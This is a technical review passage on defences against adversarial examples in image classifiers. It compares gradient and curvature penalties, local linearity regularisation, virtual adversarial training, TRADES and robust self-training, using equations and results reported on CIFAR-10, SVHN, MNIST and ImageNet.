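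They also observed that gradients were much smaller on training images than on test images. A penalty can therefore make gradients small on the training set but leave them larger on new inputs. When they continued training after the loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy sometimes rose a little further while robustness fell severely.

### PGD as the power method

A gradient penalty corresponds to an attacker who takes one step. For attackers who take many, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved an exact equivalence with a penalty on the Jacobian. It holds under these conditions:

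- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the whole ball around x lies inside one linear region. No hidden unit switches on or off within the ball, so f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ exactly.
- The attacker maximises the change in the logits, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q, instead of the classification loss. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the clean input plus λ times this maximum.
- The ball uses an ℓp norm, and p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.
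- The PGD step size goes to infinity. Each step then overrides the previous position, and projection puts the new point on the edge of the ball.

Under these conditions, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with the penalty

λε‖J(x)‖_{p,q}, where ‖J‖_{p,q} = max_{‖v‖_p = 1} ‖Jv‖_q

The operator norm ‖J‖_{p,q} is the most that J can stretch any input of unit size. When p and q are both 2, it is the largest singular value of J.

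The proof compares PGD with the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. The power method starts from a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose Jᵀ, rescales the result and repeats. Suppose J stretches one input direction by a factor of 3 and a perpendicular one by 1, and the starting vector contains equal amounts of both. Multiplying by J makes the ratio 3 to 1, and multiplying by Jᵀ makes it 9 to 1. After three rounds the ratio is 729 to 1, so the vector points almost entirely in the most-stretched direction.

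PGD does the same thing inside a linear region. If the current perturbation is εv, the forward pass multiplies it by J, changing the logits by εJv. Backpropagation to the input then multiplies by Jᵀ. The infinitely large step removes the old position's contribution, and projection rescales the result. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls, only the form of the rescaling changes.

One reason gradient penalties and training on single-step attacks tend to protect poorly against iterative attacks is that they make only one backward pass, starting from a direction in logit space set by the loss function. With cross-entropy, that direction is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class. It generally differs from the direction that leads back to the input change the network stretches most, which takes several rounds to find.

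The theorem equates two procedures, neither of which is guaranteed to find the true maximum. Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard for several choices of p and q, including when the input change is bounded in ℓ∞ and the change in logits is measured in ℓ2. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary PGD training, since that uses cross-entropy, modest steps and balls that span many linear regions.

Roth and colleagues therefore tested whether the correspondence holds approximately in practice. They trained a seven-layer network and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, adjusting the strength of the penalty until clean accuracy matched that of adversarial training. They found the penalised and adversarially trained networks equally robust to ten-step attacks. Both methods reduced the Jacobian's singular values and made the networks close to linear across the training ball. Penalising each layer's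 weights to lower a global Lipschitz bound had almost no effect on robustness. The Jacobian penalty saves no computation, because finding the direction the Jacobian stretches most takes as many passes through the network as PGD.

### A flat loss that turns steep

The equivalence fails when the slope at the data point is a poor guide to the rest of the ball. Let t be the distance moved along one input direction, and suppose

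L(x + t) = 0 if |t| ≤ 0.015, and 100(|t| − 0.015) otherwise

The gradient at x is zero, so the gradient penalty and the worst-case loss estimated from it are both zero. With ε = 0.03, however, the attacker can reach the edge of the ball, where the loss is 100 × 0.015 = 1.5. If this is a cross-entropy loss, the probability of the correct class has dropped from 1 to about 0.22.

PGD also fails here if it starts at x, where the gradient is zero. A starting point drawn uniformly from the ball lands on one of the two slopes half the time, and from there PGD climbs to the edge. Adversarial training with random starts will therefore eventually find the steep part, but a penalty on the gradient at x cannot detect it, however large the penalty's weight.

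Something similar happens in real networks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Ten-step PGD failed on about 25 of them (0.25%). The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on the images where PGD failed and about 3,000 where it succeeded. But AutoAttack reduced the network's robust accuracy to 0.00%, so the images with tiny gradients were no safer than the others. A penalty that rewards tiny gradients could encourage this kind of gradient masking.

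### Penalising curvature

One remedy is to penalise changes in the gradient as well as its size. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, measures how quickly the gradient changes. A large eigenvalue of H means the loss bends sharply in some direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. They continued training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on adversarial images. Beforehand, the network had 38.0% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 4/255 and only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards, it had 61.0% under the fast gradient sign method and 56.9% under PGD. When the loss is nearly linear, a single step finds a perturbation almost as damaging as the one found in 20 steps.

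They also worked out how curvature affects the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the loss must rise by c to change the prediction, the gradient has length ‖g‖, and ν > 0 is the largest eigenvalue of H. If a quadratic function describes the loss exactly, then the shortest perturbation r that changes the prediction satisfies

‖r‖₂ ≥ (‖g‖₂/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

When c = 1 and ‖g‖₂ = 1, the bound approaches 1, the distance for a straight slope, as ν approaches zero. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24, so two networks with the same loss and gradient at a data point can differ fourfold in this bound because of curvature alone. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In adversarially fine-tuned networks, the two directions were close, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

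This finding does not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, because a linear loss is dangerous only if it is steep. A loss with a gentle slope at the data point and little curvature stays low across the whole ball.

The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, too many to compute at every training step. The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, CURE (curvature regularisation), instead compares the gradient at two points:

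‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to unit length, and h is a small distance. CURE uses this direction because the loss tends to bend most along it. The finite distance matters for ReLU networks, whose logits have a second derivative of zero almost everywhere and change slope only at kinks. In the flat-then-steep example, the gradient jumps from 0 to 100 between x and a point 0.02 away, so comparing gradients over that distance detects the jump, while comparing them over 0.01 misses it. CURE would also need at least a slight slope at x, because the sign of a zero gradient gives no direction.

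CURE needs two backward passes per update, while a strong PGD search needs around ten. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it to already trained networks for only 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide network reached 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. A smaller network reached 36.3%, compared with 43.7%. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was less effective than PGD, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gains. Low curvature seems to account for much, but not all, of what adversarial training achieves.

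### Penalising departures from a straight line

Another approach measures how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere in the ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define

γ(ε, x) = max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

For every perturbation in the ball, it follows that

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x)

This follows because the change in loss equals the linear prediction g·δ plus the prediction's error, and γ is the largest that error can be. In the flat-then-steep example, g·δ is zero and γ is 1.5, the amount the gradient penalty misses.

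Their training method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), minimises

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ′|

where δ′ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation fails worst, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. This brings back a search within the ball, this time for the point of greatest error. The search can miss that point, so the γ it finds may be too small and the inequality gives no certificate in practice. But the search works with fewer steps than an ordinary adversarial one.

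Qin and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10. Networks adversarially trained with one or two PGD steps had 0% robust accuracy under the researchers' strongest attack. The loss around the training images had become highly jagged, with γ around 10, so short searches no longer found the points with high loss. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to about 46%. A network trained to minimise γ instead, using two search steps, reached 44.5%.

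That two-step experiment had no gradient term (μ was zero), so penalising γ was enough to control the slope as well. Qin and colleagues explain this by the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so a perturbation that changes the logits usually bends the loss. A nearly linear loss therefore suggests that the logits hardly change. They used this to derive a bound on |g·δ|, which depends on a quadratic approximation and is tightest when the network is confident in the correct class. Including the gradient term still helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

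They then compared several training methods on the same wide CIFAR-10 network. All used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because the method assumes a smooth loss. The multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class in turn, while the untargeted attack aims for whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
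| Adversarial | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training was the most accurate method under the untargeted attack. Under the multi-targeted attack, its accuracy fell by more than five points while LLR's fell by about two, which made LLR the most accurate. Qin and colleagues suggest that LLR lost less because a weak attack is nearly as effective as a strong one when the loss is close to linear.

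On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, LLR with two search steps had 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. The accuracy figures come from the first 1,000 test images and an untargeted attack, since targeting each of the 1,000 classes would have taken days. LLR's advantage in robust accuracy disappeared at a budget of 16/255, where both methods had about 6%, and its clean accuracy was lower, at 51.2% compared with 64.1%.

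### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

After these results, a plain gradient penalty looked like an inferior choice. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to it in 2024 with a newer kind of network and got much better results. They trained a Swin transformer, an image model with smooth activation functions, to minimise

0.8 L(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇_x L‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ, which is 0.225, accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The penalty is the ℓ1 norm because the attacker is an ℓ∞ one, and training used only unperturbed images. The comparison was adversarial training with three PGD steps. Both networks started from the same kind of pretrained model.

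| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap grows from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 points at the largest, as expected, since the approximation becomes less accurate with distance. But the adversarial network was trained at 4/255, and an adversarial network trained for smaller budgets might have widened the gap at those budgets. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

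If each forward or backward run through the network counts as one pass, the gradient penalty takes five passes per batch, ordinary training takes two, and three-step adversarial training takes eight. Measured times closely matched these counts. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, about 63% of the 2.94 seconds it took with adversarial training.

The choice of activation function was crucial. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made versions of a pretrained ResNet-50 with ReLU or one of two smooth alternatives, GELU or SiLU, and trained each version both ways.

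| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by one or two points under adversarial training and by more than 23 points under the gradient penalty. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so as training gradually changes the weights, a unit's slope can jump, and the input gradient jumps with it. Gradient descent relies on gradual changes, so it isn't guaranteed to reduce a penalty on this gradient. The ReLU network also had low clean accuracy, which is consistent with training failing to fit the objective at all, rather than fitting it but leaving steep slopes nearby. Even with smooth networks, training could collapse without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning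 rate.

These experiments suggest that some earlier poor results came from the activation function rather than the penalty. The penalty still has the basic weakness of measuring the slope at only one point, but smooth activations make abrupt changes of slope less likely.

The direction of the gradient may matter as well as its size. In ordinary networks, large gradients tend to fall on flat areas of the image, and the correlation between gradient size and edge strength is about −0.45. In both kinds of robust network, it was about +0.56. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore trained a network to align its gradients with image edges, without penalising their size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, well below the other robust networks but far above the 0% of an ordinarily trained network.

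### Training without input gradients

All these methods differentiate the loss or the logits with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid this by working out sensitive directions from a network's activations. Their method starts from an identity. A ReLU layer replaces a vector z by ½(z + |z|), where |z| makes every entry non-negative. Since |z| has the same length as z, a reflection can turn one into the other. The layer's effect on that particular z is then

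ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z

where I is the identity matrix and v is a unit vector along z − |z|. Each ReLU layer thus removes the part of z that lies along a single direction. The forward pass already computes everything needed to find it.

For each layer, Johnson and Rim take the difference ReLU(z) − z and pass it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed, which gives a vector in logit space. They add a random multiple of this vector to the network's logits and penalise the cross-entropy between the result and the network's own predicted class. Updating the weights still requires backpropagation, but no step computes a gradient with respect to the input.

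A related calculation runs the difference backwards through the earlier layers to find directions in input space. The MNIST network had seven of these directions in a 784-dimensional input space. At one perturbation budget, AutoAttack fooled the ordinary network on 28.01% of digits. Removing the part of each perturbation along the seven directions cut this to 9.20%, while removing the part along seven random directions cut it only to 25.42%. Much of the network's vulnerability therefore lies along directions that can be computed from its activations.

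The training results are more modest. This table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the perturbation's ℓ2 length as a share of the image's length.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Johnson and Rim | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 5% | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 10% | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 15% | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

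Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches three-step PGD training up to a budget of 2%. The undefended network also classifies 98.63% of digits correctly at that budget, so defences have little room to differ and larger budgets are more informative. At 10%, the method recovers most of the accuracy that the ordinary network loses to the attack, but it is about four points less accurate than three-step training. It takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, which is far less than 40-step training but only slightly less than three-step training. Johnson and Rim tested it only on MNIST and do not claim that it would work on larger images.

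### Stable predictions with unstable gradients

A network can have a stable output and an unstable gradient. The function 0.001 sin(1000t) stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope swings between 1 and −1 over a distance of about 0.003. Adversarial training limits how far the loss can rise within the ball, but it does not directly limit how often the gradient changes direction.

This matters to people who use gradients to explain predictions. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the score of the predicted class, and the simplest kind is the input gradient. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared these maps in ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using the image datasets CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes).

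When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the prediction unchanged, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary ones. But a measure that compares the change in the map with the change in the logits got worse on all three datasets. Lower scores are better on this measure, and for plain gradients the score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette.

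Part of this increase could come from the measure itself, which divides by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes that change smaller, so the score can rise even if the map is no less stable than before. The result is therefore evidence that gradients stabilize less than logits do, and weaker evidence that adversarial training makes gradients erratic.

Bhusal and colleagues proved that how much the gradient can change in a single-layer network depends on the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. This suggested smoothing the network's internal signals, so they added a block that blurs the activations after an early layer and left the adversarial training otherwise unchanged. The score fell from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.88 to 2.77 on ImageNette, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under PGD changed by less than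 1.5 points on each dataset.

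## Stable outputs without labels: virtual adversarial training and TRADES

The loss depends on the correct label, so a penalty on its slope or curvature needs labelled images. A consistency penalty does not, because it only compares the output probabilities p(x) and p(x + δ). The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

where p_k and q_k are the two probabilities of class k. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters: for p = (0.99, 0.01) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p ‖ q) is 0.64 and KL(q ‖ p) is 1.61. If p puts all its probability on the correct class y, KL(p ‖ q) becomes −log q_y, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A consistency penalty is therefore much like cross-entropy with the network's own output in place of the label.

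### Finding the most sensitive direction

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed searching an ℓ2 ball for the perturbation r that changes the output most, as measured by

D(r) = KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)), with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

Training adds the largest value of D to the ordinary loss. This method is called virtual adversarial training (VAT) because the network's current output serves as a "virtual" label.

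A single gradient step from the clean input cannot find this perturbation. D is never negative and equals zero at r = 0, so r = 0 is a minimum and the first derivative there is zero. For small r, the second-order term is what remains:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. If r has components c₁, c₂, … along the eigenvectors of H, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, then rᵀHr = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …, where the squared components add up to at most ε². The sum is largest when r has length ε and lies along the eigenvector for λ₁, which gives D ≈ ½ε²λ₁. To second order, VAT therefore penalises the largest eigenvalue of H.

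For a two-class linear model that assigns probability p to the positive class, the only nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖₂². In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs and a score of 0.5, this is about 0.072, so a perturbation of length 1 should give a divergence of 0.036. The exact divergence is 0.037 if the perturbation lowers the score and 0.034 if it raises it. VAT thus penalises moves towards and away from the decision boundary almost equally, while adversarial training penalises only the move that raises the loss. The factor p(1 − p) also makes the penalty much larger near the boundary, about 35 times larger at a score of 0.5 than at a score of 5.

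Computing the eigenvectors of H directly would take too long, so VAT uses power iteration, the same procedure that Roth and colleagues connected to PGD. It also avoids building H. The gradient of D is zero at r = 0, so at a nearby point ξd it is approximately ξHd. One step of power iteration is then:

1. Draw a random unit vector d.
2. Compute the gradient of D at r = ξd, where ξ is tiny (10⁻⁶ in the later experiments).
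3. Rescale that gradient to length ε and use it as the perturbation.

The weight update holds both the perturbation and the clean output p(x) fixed, so it moves the perturbed output towards the clean one. Miyato and colleagues also tried differentiating the perturbation with respect to the weights, but this derivative was too volatile to be useful.

One step is usually enough. In the follow-up paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) tried one, two and four steps on CIFAR-10 and got test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%. They inferred that λ₁ was much larger than λ₂. Having few classes also helps. With ten classes, H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so one multiplication by H removes every part of the random vector outside a nine-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space.

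### Learning from a few labels

Miyato and colleagues designed VAT to improve accuracy on clean test images when only a few training images have labels. It applies the penalty to every image and the ordinary loss only to the labelled ones. They illustrated the effect with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. At first the decision boundary cut through clusters of points, where the penalty was high. Training pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters, so the network gave the unlabelled points in each cluster the same label as the labelled ones.

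The 2015 experiments included SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. With 1,000 labels and shrunken images, VAT cut the test error of a simple network from 43.21% to 24.63%. Convolutional networks did much better in 2017:

| Method | SVHN error, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations, small network | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| VAT, small network | 6.83% | 14.87% |
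| Π model (earlier consistency method), large network | 5.43% | 16.55% |
| VAT, large network | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| VAT with entropy penalty, large network | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| The same with shifted and flipped images | 3.86% | 10.55% |

With the entropy penalty, which favors confident predictions, VAT had the lowest published error on both datasets at the time. The comparison with random perturbations shows that choosing the direction helps. Averaged over random directions, the second-order penalty is ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue of H, which is much smaller than the largest eigenvalue because nearly all of the 3,072 eigenvalues are zero.

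These results provide little evidence about robustness. Miyato and colleagues chose ε to maximise clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the best value produced perturbed images that were almost unrecognisable. Networks trained with VAT did make fewer mistakes on perturbed images, but the test used VAT's own perturbations instead of a strong attack such as PGD with many steps.

VAT is still used for learning without labels. *CPDA* (2026), a method for adapting time-series models to unlabelled data from a new source, includes it to keep predictions stable around each input. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) showed that VAT is a special case of a broader penalty. The broader method searches for the perturbation with the highest ratio of output change to input change and penalises any amount by which that ratio exceeds a chosen Lipschitz constant.

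### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used a similar penalty to defend against attacks. Their method, TRADES, starts from the observation that a classifier can fail on a norm ball in two ways. It may misclassify the original input, which is a natural error. Or it may classify the original correctly but change its prediction somewhere in the ball, which is a boundary error. No input can do both, so

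robust error = natural error + boundary error

Six inputs lie on a number line at −3, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 3. The correct label is negative for the first two and positive for the other four. A classifier predicts "positive" above zero and "negative" below it, and an attacker can move each input by up to ε = 1. The classifier gets −0.5 wrong, so natural error is 1/6. It gets 0.5 right, but an attacker can push it below zero, so boundary error is also 1/6. Robust error is the sum of the two, 2/6. Moving the threshold to −1.25 corrects the mistake at −0.5, but now −2 and −0.5 are both within 1 of the threshold. Natural error falls to zero, boundary error rises to 2/6, and robust error stays the same.

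Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A constant classifier has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%. The example doesn't establish whether real images force such a trade-off.

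### The TRADES loss

Both errors are counts, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with smooth upper bounds. Suppose a two-class classifier predicts the sign of a score f(x), and φ is a decreasing, non-negative loss with φ(0) ≥ 1. The boundary error is then at most the average of

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} φ(f(x) f(x + δ) / λ)

for any λ > 0. If some perturbation crosses the decision boundary, the two scores have opposite signs, their product is at most zero, and φ is at least 1. Every boundary error therefore adds at least 1 to the total. For more than two classes, the method replaces φ with a multi-class loss. In its usual form, TRADES minimises

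E [ L(f_θ(x), y) + β max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

where β = 1/λ sets the weight of stability against accuracy. Zhang and colleagues proved the bound for two classes and describe the multi-class version as heuristic.

TRADES searches for the perturbation using PGD, with the KL divergence in place of the classification loss. As in VAT, the gradient is zero at the clean input, so the search starts from a tiny random perturbation. It takes ten steps on CIFAR-10, while VAT takes one. TRADES also lets the weight update change the outputs for both the clean and perturbed inputs, so they move towards each other. Adversarial logit pairing, a related method, uses the label to find the attack and then penalises the distance between the two outputs.

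With a small network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD by only another 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by just 0.25 points over the whole range.

Zhang and colleagues also trained wide networks and attacked them with 20 PGD steps. Subtracting their accuracies gives the two parts of robust error:

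| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 12.70% | 40.26% | 52.96% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.36% | 39.50% | 50.86% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% |

With β = 6, TRADES had a natural error rate 2.4 points higher than adversarial training and a boundary error rate 12 points lower. True boundary error rates are probably higher than measured, because a stronger attack would find more errors. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues tuned the attack in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and reduced the β = 6 network's accuracy under attack from 56.6% to 55.4%.

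Some TRADES runs are much less robust than PGD tests indicate. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports runs in which Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy more than PGD did, a sign of gradient masking. The problem can appear in one run and not in another with identical settings. It was more common with small β, small batches and high learning rates.

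### Inputs the network already gets wrong

If the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class on the clean input, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy loss at the perturbed input. VAT, TRADES and adversarial training then all push the perturbed output towards the correct label, but they differ when the clean prediction is wrong.

Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.10. For simplicity, suppose the attacker can choose between only two perturbed inputs, u and v.

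| Input | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | KL from clean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| u | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.08 |
| v | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Adversarial training selects u, where the loss is highest, and raises the probability of the correct class there. VAT and TRADES select v, where the output has changed most, even though the network is least wrong there. VAT then pushes the correct class's probability at v from 0.50 towards 0.10, which reinforces the mistake. TRADES pulls the outputs at v and the clean input together, while its accuracy term raises the correct class's probability at the clean input. With β = 6, the penalty is 2.2, about as large as the accuracy loss of 2.3.

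*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as a problem with TRADES. The exact split counts boundary errors only on correctly classified inputs, but the TRADES penalty applies to every input. MART, a 2020 successor, trains on the correct label at the perturbed input and multiplies the KL penalty by 1 − p_y(x) (*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, 2021). The penalty's weight is 0.9 in the example above and would be 0.1 if the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.90. This weights the penalty most heavily on misclassified inputs, but training on the label also pushes the perturbed output toward the correct class, so the two outputs are less likely to agree on a wrong answer.

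Having many classes causes another difficulty. *THAT* (2021) argues that classes with almost no probability, which people would normally ignore, can then make up most of the KL term.

### More images without more labels

Training still needs some labels for the accuracy term, because without that term a classifier that gave every image the same output would be optimal. The consistency term can use any image, labeled or not, which matters because much of the difficulty is making stability carry over to new images. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, point out that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images but only 46% on test images, where most of its failures were boundary errors.

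Carmon and colleagues tested this idea with a method called robust self-training. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and used its predictions as labels (pseudo-labels) for the unlabelled ones. They then trained a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss. For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, choosing those that a classifier rated most likely to belong to the ten classes. For SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra training images.

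| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: TRADES, 50,000 labelled | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10: robust self-training, 500,000 unlabelled added | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10: ordinary self-training, same images | 96.4% | 0% |
| SVHN: 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN: 531,000 unlabelled added | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN: 531,000 labelled added | 97.5% | 86.4% |

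Unlike a larger β, the extra images improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. True labels for the extra SVHN images would have raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points. But the images alone did not improve robustness, as the result for ordinary self-training shows. Carmon and colleagues also found that training with 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the 500,000 unlabelled images gave higher robust accuracy than training with all 50,000 labels and no extra images.

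In an independent study, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed those of 32,000 others. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 32.5% when they trained on the labelled images alone, 54.1% when they added the unlabelled images, and 55.5% when they restored every label. Adding the 32,000 images without labels therefore gave 21.6 of the 23 points gained by adding them with labels. With images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, their method raised the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.58% to 56.30%, measured with a stronger attack.

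Pseudo-labels worked better than a pure consistency penalty. Carmon and colleagues adapted VAT to the same task, and it scored 3 to 6 points below robust self-training. Uesato and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with a KL penalty whose target was the network's own current output. With many unlabelled images, pseudo-labels did clearly better on CIFAR-10 and about the same on SVHN, and combining the two worked best. One likely reason for the advantage of pseudo-labels is that they stay fixed throughout training, so a network that gave similar outputs for every image would have a high loss.

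Carmon and colleagues also proved that pseudo-labels can produce a robust classifier in a simple model where two classes form clouds of points around μ and −μ. Multiplying each input by its label (+1 or −1) and averaging gives an estimate of μ, which serves as a linear classifier. With only a few labeled inputs, the estimate is rough and the classifier beats chance on clean inputs but fails under attack. The pseudo-labels it assigns are often wrong, but these errors mainly shrink the new average without turning it away from μ. With enough inputs, the noise averages out. Robust learning in this model still requires far more inputs than ordinary learning, but the additional inputs need no labels.

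The extra images must resemble the original ones. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so the match in these experiments was unusually good, but Carmon and colleagues still saw gains when only half of the extra images were relevant. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images added 1.83 points of robust accuracy, but that images further down the ranking were less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class. The record-setting networks later used synthetic images instead. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) aims instead to match the robustness from a large unlabelled set with a small one, by selecting the most useful images or generating them.

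### Consistency penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes to the penalty have brought small gains. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) modifies a fast form of adversarial training that penalises the squared distance between the outputs for a randomly perturbed image and an attacked one. It replaces that distance with KL terms in both directions, weighted differently, and adds a third term that pulls the attacked output towards the clean one. A small CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 57.46% accuracy under ten-step PGD, 1.38 points above the original method. However, ten-step PGD is a fairly weak test. In the same experiments, a network trained with ordinary PGD scored 53.39% under that attack and 48.93% under AutoAttack, a difference more than three times as large as the reported gain.

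*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that a different loss, ADV-COMP-SUM, improves on TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy by 1.12 points and clean accuracy by 2.54. On SVHN, the gains were 0.29 and 0.95. Since both accuracies rose, the drop in clean accuracy under TRADES must come partly from the choice of loss.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier work on adding consistency penalties to adversarial training. It concludes that the penalties greatly reduce robust overfitting late in training but only slightly improve the network saved at its most robust point, usually with some loss of clean accuracy. Someone who already stops training at that point would therefore gain little from them.

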